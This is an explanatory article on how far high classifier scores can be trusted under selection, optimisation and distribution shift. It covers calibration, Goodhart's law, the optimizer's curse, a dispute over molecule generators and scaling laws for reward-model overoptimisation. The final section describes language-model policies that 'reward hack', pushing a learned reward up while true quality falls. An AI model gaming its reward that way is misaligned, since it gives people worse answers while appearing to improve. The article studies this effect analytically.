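# How far a classifier's high score can be trusted when inputs are optimised against it or come from a new distribution

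## What a classifier's score means

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might sort chest X-rays by whether they show pneumonia, molecules by whether they are active, or stories by whether somebody gets hurt. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learned the task from labelled examples, and most give each input a score between 0 and 1. People usually read this score as the probability that the input has the property in question. The true property is the pneumonia, drug activity or injury itself, and the score is only an indicator of it.

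The strength of a 0.99 score as evidence depends on how the input got that score. For example, an X-ray that a classifier scores at 0.99 for a disease may come from a hospital's routine work. It may also be the highest-scoring of a million, come from a different make of scanner, or have been altered pixel by pixel until its score rose. The disease can be present at very different rates in these groups, even when the scores are the same.

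### From input to score

Write x for the input and y for its label, with y = 1 if the input has the property and y = 0 if it does not. A network with two classes to tell apart passes x through its layers and ends with a single real number z, the logit. The sigmoid function σ squeezes the logit into a score:

s = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score s of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, 5 gives 0.993 and 10 gives 0.99995. Each extra unit of logit multiplies the odds, s / (1 − s), by about 2.7. When the score is close to 1, even a large increase in the logit barely changes it, so differences between very high scores are easier to see in the logits. With K classes, the network produces K logits, z_1 to z_K, and the softmax function turns them into K probabilities that sum to one. The k-th probability is e^(z_k) divided by the sum of all the e^(z_j).

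Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the log loss, or cross-entropy. For one example this is −log s if y = 1 and −log(1 − s) if y = 0, so when y = 1, a score of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6 and a score of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. The expected loss is lowest only when the score equals the real conditional probability P(Y = 1 | X = x), which is the main reason for reading a score as a probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) starts from this standard result.

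But the expectation is taken over the training distribution, the source of the training examples. Training corrects wrong scores on the kinds of input this source supplies often, because those scores raise the loss. Scores on inputs it never supplies don't affect the loss, so they depend on how the network happens to extrapolate. Even on familiar inputs the fit is imperfect, because training uses a finite sample. Guo and colleagues observed that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by pushing scores closer to 0 and 1 than new examples justify. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, regard this kind of overfitting as one likely cause of overconfidence but doubt that it is a full explanation, because in theoretical work on logistic regression, calibration does not simply worsen as models grow.

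### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated if, for every value s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

where S is the score of a randomly drawn input. Of the inputs scored 0.9, 90% have the property.

The formula describes groups of inputs, and whether it holds depends on which inputs the classifier receives. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.5 to both frontal and lateral scans, and the disease is present in 20% of the frontal scans and 80% of the lateral ones. If a hospital receives equal numbers of each, the score is correct, because the disease is present in half of the scans overall. If the hospital starts to receive only frontal scans, the score overstates the risk by a factor of two and a half, though neither the classifier nor the relation between scans and disease has changed. Much of what can go wrong with high scores also comes from a change in the inputs.

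Researchers usually summarise miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a score S and the share of inputs with that score that are true cases (Y = 1): E[ |P(Y = 1 | S) − S| ]. In real data, few inputs usually have exactly the same score, so researchers group scores into bins, take the gap between the mean score and the share of true cases in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of inputs. Here is an invented example with 100 scans, 34 of them from patients who have the disease.

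| Scores in bin | Scans | Mean score | With disease | Gap | Gap × share of scans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.5 | 50 | 0.10 | 4 (8%) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.60 | 15 (50%) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| above 0.9 | 20 | 0.95 | 15 (75%) | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.08. The largest gap, 0.20 in the top bin, is the maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues suggest for high-risk uses. Because the ECE is an average, it can hide errors among very high scores. If only 1% of inputs score above 0.99, the classifier could be wrong on all of them and the ECE would rise by no more than 0.01.

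Binning can make the ECE inaccurate. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) describes a bin where half the inputs score 0.35 and half score 0.65, while the correct score for all of them is 0.5. The errors cancel and the ECE is zero, though every score is off by 0.15. Narrower bins reduce the cancelling but leave fewer inputs in each. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) sorts nine predictions into five bins, then into ten, and half of the ten are empty. With more than two classes, researchers usually compute the ECE from the top class's probability and the share of correct answers, as in the benchmark figures below.

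The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and label, (1/n) Σ (s_i − y_i)², and needs no bins. Lower is better. It is the sum of miscalibration and the uncertainty about the label that remains once the score is known. If every scan in the table had its bin's mean score, the Brier score would be 0.16, of which miscalibration would account for only 0.01.

### Ranking is a separate skill

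A classifier that gives every scan a score of 0.34, the overall rate of disease, has an ECE of zero. But its Brier score is 0.22, worse than the previous classifier's, and it is useless for deciding which patient to see first. Pavlovic makes the same point with a model that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 for each of ten pictures, seven of which show cats.

A classifier can also rank cases perfectly while its scores are far from the true probabilities. For example, a classifier that scores every diseased scan 0.02 and every healthy scan 0.01 ranks all the diseased scans above the healthy ones, yet 100% of the scans scored 0.02 are diseased. The common measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case, with ties counting half. The AUC is 1 for this classifier and 0.5 for the one that always gives 0.34.

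A chemist with the budget to test a hundred compounds needs ranking. A doctor weighing a risky operation needs calibration as well. Of the two, calibration is the cheaper to repair, because any strictly increasing function of the score leaves the ranking alone. Two such repairs recur throughout the literature:

Platt scaling: s′ = σ(a·z + b), with a > 0

Temperature scaling: s′ = σ(z / T), with T > 0

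The network's weights stay frozen. An engineer takes labelled examples not used in training and picks the a and b, or the single temperature T, that give the lowest log loss on them. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. For example, a logit of 4 gives a score of 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 2. With many classes, the engineer divides every logit by the same T. According to Mattei and Loureiro, this is the only linear rescaling that never changes the predicted class.

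Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. Their networks were overconfident, and for years researchers considered this typical. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image models are instead underconfident on familiar data. Temperature scaling also helped these models, cutting the ECE of one, ConvNeXt, from 9.4% to 1.6%.

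Mattei and Loureiro prove that if a classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration examples, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every score into 0 or 1. This can easily happen when the calibration set is small. The more accurate the classifier, the fewer errors there are for estimating how confident it should be. Temperature scaling also assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the calibration examples and the new inputs come from the same distribution.

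### Thresholds and error rates

To act on a score, someone has to choose a threshold t and treat inputs that score at or above it differently from the rest. The false negative rate is the share of true cases that score below the threshold, P(S < t | Y = 1), and the false positive rate is the share of non-cases that score at or above it, P(S ≥ t | Y = 0). In the table, a threshold of 0.5 gives 4 false negatives among the 34 diseased patients (12%) and 20 false positives among the 66 healthy ones (30%). Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces the false positives to 5 (8%) but increases the false negatives to 19 (56%).

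The best threshold t depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. If a missed case is nine times as bad and the scores are calibrated, flagging everything above 0.1 minimises the expected harm from errors. With uncalibrated scores, t has to be chosen using error rates measured on labelled data.

### When the data change

Distribution shift means that the joint distribution of inputs and labels, p(x, y), differs between the data used to build the classifier and the data it is applied to. Researchers had given the kinds of shift many names before *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposed a common set. The joint distribution factors as p(y | x) p(x) or as p(x | y) p(y), and the main kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

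Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs p(x) changes while p(y | x), the chance of the property given the input, stays the same. The hospital that begins to receive only frontal scans is an example. A classifier that was only calibrated on the original mix can become miscalibrated after such a shift, while the scores of one that output p(y | x) exactly for every input would remain correct.

Under label shift, the frequency of the property, p(y), changes while p(x | y) stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients have the disease and still used during an epidemic. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray, but a patient with a cough is now much more likely to have it. The distribution of scores stays the same both for patients with pneumonia and for those without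 it, so the false positive and false negative rates at a fixed threshold don't change. However, the scores are no longer calibrated, because they now understate the probability of pneumonia.

Concept shift is a change in the relationship between input and label while the mix of inputs stays the same, as when an editor decides that a bruise now counts as an injury. After such a change, the classifier's earlier calibration and error rates may no longer hold. Real changes often combine kinds of shift, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out that an opponent trying to get past a classifier can cause any of them.

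To state how far a distribution has moved, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution Q and an old one P it is

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

with the natural logarithm, which makes the unit the nat. It is zero when the two are identical and infinite if Q produces inputs that P never would. Keeping only the top 1% of a pool by score moves the distribution by log 100, or 4.6 nats, and keeping the top millionth moves it by 13.8. That makes KL divergence a handy gauge of optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly someone has selected or changed inputs to raise the score. It is a gauge of distance only. Keeping the 1% of patients whose surnames come first in the alphabet also costs 4.6 nats, and probably does the scores no harm.

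### Four ways for score and truth to part

Someone may select the highest-scoring items from an existing pool. Someone may search for higher-scoring inputs by changing or generating them, as developers do when they train a language model against a learned score (a reward model). An attacker may alter a single input until the classifier gets it wrong, which makes it an adversarial example. The data may also start to come from a new distribution without anyone optimising against the classifier.

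These overlap with a better-known list. Goodhart's law, after a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The researcher Scott Garrabrant divided the phenomenon into four types, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, gave them a more formal statement in terms of a goal G and a metric M that stands in for it. In the regressional type, M equals G plus noise, so picking a high M also picks lucky noise. In the extremal type, selection reaches a region where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. The causal type needs an intervention: somebody acts on the metric, or on something connected with it, and the action itself breaks the link to the goal. The adversarial type needs a second agent with aims of its own, who exploits the fact that others rely on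 M. (A later paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), sorts the effects by strength instead of by cause.)

Selecting from a pool always produces the regressional effect, and also the extremal one if the pool is large enough to contain strange inputs. Search produces both and adds the causal effect, since a program that inserts the word "ambulance" into a story may raise its injury score without hurting anyone in it. Attacks on single inputs are often adversarial, but not always, because the adversarial type is defined by who is optimising against the score, while the other three are defined by how the score stops tracking what it is meant to measure. A researcher who alters an image's pixels to test her own classifier has no hostile aim, and her attack is causal because it changes the score without changing the patient's disease.

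A change of data source alone does not strictly fit any of Garrabrant's types, because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse that optimisation causes. The extremal type comes closest, because data from a new hospital, like an extreme score, can lie outside the region where the relation held. A later typology, *goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, calls such a change transfer failure, in which a relation was learned correctly but does not hold in the setting where someone relies on it.

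## Why the highest scores overstate the truth even without an attacker

Suppose a chemist scores a library of compounds with a classifier and orders the ten highest for testing. Nobody has altered the compounds, and the library resembles the classifier's training data. The ten will still often be less active than their scores suggest. A compound can reach the top of the list because it is very active or because the classifier happens to overrate it, and most compounds at the top are there for both reasons. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it is the regressional type in Garrabrant's list. A short calculation gives its size.

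### Truth plus noise

Write G for the true value of a candidate, M for the value the classifier gives it, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) for the error:

M = G + ξ

A score between 0 and 1 leaves no room for errors of constant spread, so it is easiest to think of M as a logit and of G as the logit a perfect classifier would give. Assume that G and ξ are independent and that both follow normal distributions with mean zero. Someone sees M = m and wants to know G. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of G at a value g is then proportional to

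exp(−g² / 2Var(G)) · exp(−(m − g)² / 2Var(ξ))

The left factor reflects how common a true value of g is, and the right factor how common an error of m − g is. Completing the square in the exponent turns the product into another normal density, with mean

E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

The fraction is below 1 whenever there is any noise, so the expected truth is closer to zero than m is. If the pool's mean is not zero, the expected truth's distance from that mean is m's distance multiplied by the same fraction.

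With 1,000 candidates and both variances equal to 1, M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the top M near 4.6. The fraction is one half, so the expected G of that candidate is near 2.3. These logits correspond to scores of 0.99 and 0.91. The candidate is still a good choice, since even a perfect classifier could only have found one with a G of about 3.2.

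With a million candidates instead of a thousand, the top M rises to about 6.9 and its expected G to 3.4. In this model, selecting from more candidates keeps finding better ones, but the overstatement also grows. A better classifier reduces the overstatement. If the noise variance falls to a quarter, the top M among 1,000 candidates is about 3.6 and its expected G is 2.9.

The order within a shortlist is much less reliable than the shortlist itself. With equal variances, the correlation between M and G is 0.71 in the whole pool but only 0.30 among the top 1%, because those candidates have similar values of M but still differ widely in G. The chemist has good reason to test the top ten before the rest of the library, but little reason to expect the first to be better than the tenth.

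### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts see the same effect when they compare investments. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that if analysts estimate the value of several options without bias and choose the one with the highest estimate, they should expect its true value to be lower than that estimate. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85, all of it error. With 30 such options, the average overestimate is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The winner's curse in auctions is similar, in that the contractor who wins with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

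The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced figures from a faulty simulation. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation of error apart, the analysts choose the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 given in the original paper. At two standard deviations, they choose correctly 92% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.21. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, stresses that picking the best-looking option can be right even though its estimated value is too high.

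The option with the highest estimate can be the wrong choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label, which reads 50. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of them reads 60. In the commenter's simulation, all nine held 45 coins, so anyone who chose the box with the highest label got 45 coins instead of 50.

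Classifiers can produce the same pattern, because their errors are often larger on kinds of input that were rare in training. Suppose Var(G) is 1, the noise variance is 0.25 for familiar compounds and 3 for unfamiliar ones, and both groups have a mean of zero. The expected true value is then 2.4 for a familiar compound with a logit of 3, and 1.25 for an unfamiliar one with a logit of 5. Sorting by raw logits would still put the unfamiliar compound first.

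### When a Bayesian estimate removes the bias

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as evidence about the true value. The analyst states a prior distribution for the true values, describes how accurate the estimates are, applies Bayes' rule and ranks the candidates by their posterior means. In the normal model above, the posterior mean is m multiplied by the shrinkage fraction. This lowers the values, and it can also change the ranking if the noise differs between candidates.

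If the prior and the error model are correct, choosing the option with the highest posterior mean causes no further disappointment on average. The posterior mean already takes account of every estimate, and the choice depends only on those estimates, so learning that an option came first adds no information. In the normal model with equal variances, a candidate with M = 4.6 has an expected true value of 2.3 whether it was the best of ten or the best of a million. An unbiased estimate, by contrast, is right on average over the possible errors for one fixed true value, but someone making a choice knows the estimate and not the true value.

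Calibration is the corresponding property for a classifier. If its scores are calibrated at every level, someone who picks the highest-scoring inputs from a pool of independent draws from the same source can trust those scores without correcting them. But this selection leaves only the highest scores, where there are few labelled examples to check calibration. Temperature scaling applies roughly the right correction in the normal model, since a temperature of 2 halves every logit. However, most of the scores used to fit the temperature are ordinary ones, so it may be wrong for extreme scores.

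Several commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* ask where the prior should come from, and one warns that a bad prior could mask old mistakes. A hierarchical model partly addresses this by estimating the spread of true values from the whole set of candidates. Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu tested that method in 2007 with a colleague who also wrote *The optimizer's curse*. For a classifier, labelled examples can show how large the noise usually is, and subtracting its variance from the variance of M leaves the variance of G. The shape of the noise distribution is harder to learn from a sample, and for extreme scores it matters more than the variance.

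### Why the tail of the noise matters

Suppose we keep only the candidates with M above a threshold t. A candidate with true value g passes if its noise exceeds t − g, so a better candidate needs less noise to pass. The size of this advantage depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The table shows how many times as likely a candidate with G = 1 is to pass as one with G = 0. The normal noise has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential noise has a mean of 1, and the power-law noise exceeds x with probability 1/x³.

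| Threshold | Normal noise | Exponential noise | Power-law noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 310 million | 2.7 | 1.2 |

With normal noise, candidates with slightly higher true values make up a growing share of those that pass as the threshold rises. With power-law noise, their advantage fades, because an error of 20 is almost as common as an error of 19. At a high enough threshold, the candidates that pass are those with a huge error, and their true values look like a random sample of the pool.

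*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both outcomes for noise that is independent of the truth. In the favourable case, the chance of an error falls faster than any exponential as the error grows, as with normal noise, and the truth has a finite mean but no upper limit. The expected truth among inputs scoring above the threshold then grows without bound as the threshold rises.

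In the unfavourable case, the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. The proof requires a slightly stronger condition, that the sum of two errors exceeds a very large value about twice as often as a single error does, so a huge total almost always comes from one huge error. The truth must also have a finite mean and a tail thinner than the noise's by a factor that grows somewhat faster than t. Under these conditions, the expected truth above the threshold falls back to the average of the whole pool, so extreme selection does no better than picking at random. Passing M through a sigmoid doesn't help, because the candidates stay in the same order.

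El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the correlation between the score M and the truth G among the top-scoring fraction of candidates, again mostly for independent noise. When the truth and the noise are both normal, the correlation falls to zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly if the noise is small. If the noise's standard deviation is a tenth of the truth's, their approximation suggests that the correlation remains useful until only about one candidate in 10²¹ is selected. When the truth lies between 0 and 1 and the noise is exponential, the expected truth rises as selection tightens and then levels off. Further selection is then useless but harmless, which they call a weak Goodhart's law.

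When the error follows a power law and the true value is bounded, the correlation between score and true value turns negative among top scorers, which has been called the strong version. A candidate with a low true value needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the error required, the further the actual error tends to overshoot. The worst candidates that pass therefore tend to get the highest scores. In one example with very small errors, the expected true value first rises as selection gets stricter, then drops sharply to its level without selection.

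El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit for this kind of noise. If the correlation in the whole pool is 0.9, keeping less than about the top half can be counter-productive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are for an unfavourable case and are not a general rule. When the truth also has a power-law tail, selection may not become counter-productive until a much stricter cutoff, around the top one in four million candidates in one of their examples. If the truth's tail is heavier than the noise's, the correlation among the top scorers approaches 1.

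### Noise that depends on the truth

It is hard to check the tail of a classifier's noise well enough to rely on the theorems. Kwa and colleagues tried something close to such a check with two reward models for language models. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, one reward model's scores followed a roughly normal distribution. This suggests light-tailed errors, but only indirectly, because they measured the total score and not the error in it. A sample of 16,000 also provides little information about one-in-a-million events. An additional search for high-scoring texts found only modest scores, but it covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

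Independence is the more doubtful assumption. A classifier's errors usually depend on the input, and Kwa and colleagues think their independence condition fails in practice. In their counterexample, the truth is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates with a truth between −1 and 1 get normal noise with a mean of zero, and all the others get exact scores. Although the noise is light-tailed and unbiased, selecting for higher scores eventually stops raising the expected truth. Among candidates that score 10, mediocre ones with a large error are far more common than exactly scored ones, which would need a true value of 10. Kwa and colleagues put the expected truth in the limit at 0. The reasoning behind the table above puts it at 1, because the better mediocre candidates need a smaller error to reach the same score.

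Dependence between the noise and the truth can be much worse than this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the noise has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but has heavier tails where the truth is worse. As selection becomes stricter, the expected truth falls without limit. In a related case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, where the noise is heavy-tailed and depends on the truth, making its tail lighter causes the truth to collapse faster. Selecting the highest score can also fail when the proxy is almost perfectly correlated with the truth. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a post that its author has since replaced with an updated version, describes a proxy whose correlation with the truth is about 0.99. The proxy takes whole values from 0 to 1,000 and equals the truth except at 1,000, where the truth is 0.

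### A dispute about molecules

In drug discovery, chemists use programs that design new molecules to score highly on a classifier trained to predict whether a molecule acts on a particular protein. Because these programs search for high scores and don't only select from a pool, their molecules could score highly because of quirks in the classifier. The scores would also show regression to the mean. Two research groups disagreed about which of these effects explained the same experiment.

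Renz and colleagues described the experiment in a 2019 critique that also appeared as the preprint *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*. They took three public datasets, for the proteins EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2, and split each into two random halves with the same share of active molecules. They trained three random forests. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, and its score is the share of trees that vote "active". The optimisation classifier was trained on one half of the data, the model control on the same half with a different random seed, and the data control on the other half. Three search programs then designed molecules to raise the score of the optimisation classifier alone. One mutated and recombined molecules, another was a neural network trained repeatedly on its own best designs, and the third moved a swarm of points through a numerical map of chemical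 structures.

The optimisation score rose faster than both control scores, which sometimes fell. All three classifiers were supposed to predict the same property, so Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting features peculiar to one classifier or to its training data. They advised stopping a search once the control scores stop rising. This advice has a drawback when data are scarce, because the data control needs examples that could have improved the optimisation classifier.

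This conclusion depends on Renz and colleagues' assumption that the classifiers would agree about high-scoring molecules that had not been optimised. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) questioned that assumption, and the model of truth plus noise gives a reason to doubt it. If a control classifier has its own independent noise, its expected score for a candidate with M = m equals the expected truth. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the top one scores 4.6 on the classifier used to select it but has an expected score of only about 2.3 on the control, even without optimisation.

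Langevin and colleagues set aside 10% of each dataset before training. Few of these molecules scored highly, so they enlarged the held-out set tenfold with close chemical variants. The average gap between the optimisation score and the data-control score grew with the optimisation score, reaching about 0.3 among the highest scorers in all three datasets. For EGFR, even the held-out molecules with the highest optimisation scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data-control scores below 0.2. A search that exploited no errors in the classifier would therefore probably not have pushed the data-control score much higher. The gap between the optimisation score and the model-control score did not grow in this way, perhaps because two forests trained on the same examples share many of their errors.

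The small datasets help to explain the disagreement. Only 40 of 842 molecules were active in the first, 140 of 667 in the second and 59 of 842 in the third. After the split, each EGFR classifier was trained on about 20 active molecules.

Langevin and colleagues then checked whether the initial disagreement was large enough to account for the whole effect. At regular points in each search, they drew control scores at random from held-out molecules whose optimisation scores were similar to those of the designed molecules. This gave a range in which 95% of control scores should fall if the search added nothing to the initial disagreement. The designed molecules' actual control scores did not fall below that range. Renz and colleagues had also noticed that the designed molecules resembled the first half of the data more than the second. For EGFR and DRD2, Langevin and colleagues found the same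 bias among high-scoring molecules that the search had not produced.

Langevin and colleagues also built two tasks in which the classifiers agreed from the start. For the protein ALDH1, they matched similar molecules in pairs, 18 active and 46 inactive, and put one of each pair in each half of the data. For JAK2, they kept the data but used 200 trees instead of 100 and required at least three training examples in each leaf, to reduce overfitting. In both tasks the control scores now stayed close to the optimisation score. But they also started these searches from held-out molecules, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of a large public database. Starting from held-out molecules keeps a search closer to the kind of molecules the classifiers were trained on, so better-matched classifiers may not be the only reason the scores stayed close.

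Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that the searches may still exploit biases. Their result shows that initial disagreement between the classifiers is a sufficient explanation, but it does not rule out exploitation, as they claim elsewhere in the paper. A 95% range based on few high-scoring molecules can also be wide enough to hide a moderate effect. Agreement between classifiers did not guarantee sensible chemistry either. In the ALDH1 task, one program designed molecules with repeated tetrazole rings and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds, which look nothing like usable drugs, even though the control scores had risen along with the score being optimised.

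Gendreau, Turk and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations*, used a neural network as a simulated laboratory test instead of relying on a second classifier, so every designed molecule had a known "true" value. Many of the molecules they finally selected were false positives, even when the classifiers had performed excellently on ordinary test data. This confirms that high scores can mislead after a search, but false positives alone cannot settle the dispute, because plain selection also produces them.

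### Measuring what the search adds

The dispute does suggest a useful test, which is to measure how far the control score falls below the original score, and compare that gap with the gap among untouched inputs that have the same original score. Without this comparison, a lower control score is not evidence of exploitation. Suppose designed molecules scoring 0.8 average 0.35 on a control classifier, while untouched molecules scoring 0.8 average 0.50. The gap for the designed molecules is 0.45, but the untouched molecules already have a gap of 0.30. Only the remaining 0.15 needs another explanation, such as exploitation or a move into unfamiliar chemistry.

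*Automated patent extraction powers generative modeling in focused chemical spaces* (2023) makes a similar distinction for designed molecules, using terms from earlier work by Kajino and colleagues. Reusing bias comes from using the same data to design molecules and to judge them, and misspecification bias comes from a predictor being unreliable far from its training data. More data, or a forest that overfits less, reduces the gap among untouched inputs. A larger gap among optimised inputs is a reason to restrict the search.

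The test needs a control classifier trained on separate examples, because the control's score will rise along with the optimisation classifier's if they share the same errors. It also needs enough untouched inputs at the score in question. The highest-scoring held-out EGFR molecules only reached 0.5 to 0.6, so we cannot use them to estimate the gap to expect at 0.8. If all the classifiers make the same mistake, the gap will not reveal it, but laboratory tests would. A chemist who can test 50 molecules could choose 25 designed ones and 25 untouched ones with matching scores, and compare how many in each group are active.

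## Training or searching against a learned score

The molecule-design programs searched for inputs that a classifier would score highly. Developers of language models do the same on a much larger scale. Because no formula captures qualities like helpfulness, they train a classifier to predict which answers people prefer, then search for answers that score highly or train a model to produce them. Experiments on this practice show most clearly how true quality changes under optimisation pressure, because researchers can increase the pressure in small steps and measure both the classifier's score and the true score at each step.

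### Reward models and two ways to use them

A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y), which can be any size. Its training data are comparisons in which somebody read two answers to the same prompt and marked the better one. Researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

A reward model is therefore a classifier of pairs, and its logit is the difference between two rewards. A difference of 2 means a predicted 88% chance that people prefer the first answer. Training minimises the log loss on the comparisons.

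The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model, which researchers call the policy, writes n answers to a prompt, and a program returns the one with the highest reward. The policy's weights stay the same, but the distribution of returned answers moves. To see how far, let U be the share of the policy's answers that score below the returned one. Best-of-n makes an answer with U = u more likely by a factor of n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, and log U averages −1/n for the best of n, so

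KL = log n + (n − 1)·(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The best of 10 is 1.4 nats from the original policy and the best of 1,000 is 5.9. The formula is exact if no two answers tie. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) give it as an upper bound.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. After thousands of rounds, the policy may write answers that it would almost never have produced before. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, and so maximise

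E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(policy ‖ initial policy)

where a larger λ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. If training continues to raise the proxy score while the gold score falls, the policy is in overoptimisation. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list this among several close relatives of "reward hacking", the more common name.

### Two laws of overoptimisation

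Having people judge answers at every level of optimisation pressure is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model instead. This gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and, separately, reinforcement learning without a divergence penalty. They set the initial policy's average score to zero and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

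As the pressure increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much gold score the optimisation gains at first, and β reflects how quickly that gain erodes. The square root arises because the highest of n normal draws lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and the divergence is close to log n when n is large. Even a perfect score would therefore yield gains roughly in proportion to d.

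Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10 nats, and it predicted the gold scores well. They note that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times d. The gold score falls more slowly past the peak with reinforcement learning. At twice the peak's d, a policy trained that way keeps 61% of its peak gain, while a best-of-n policy has lost all of its gain.

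As an invented example, take best-of-n with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

| Answers sampled (n) | Divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The curve is flat near its peak. Sampling between 30 and 1,000 answers gives a gold score within 5% of the best, so a rough estimate of where the peak lies is enough. Sampling 60,000 takes about 400 times as much computing power as reaching the peak and gives a worse answer.

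Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to normal noise but expect the fall itself to be mostly extremal. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length where it no longer helps. Shrinkage from normal noise cannot explain the fall, because with such noise the expected true score always rises with the proxy score. Ordinary miscalibration is not the cause either, since they rescaled each proxy's logits on validation data, much as in temperature scaling.

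Larger proxies had a smaller β and stayed reliable under more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, while using four times as many comparisons clearly helped. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

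The gold model is itself a learned score and belongs to the same family of networks as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors. The experiment also leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want. Both limitations probably make the measured fall smaller than the real one.

### Why divergence does not compare methods

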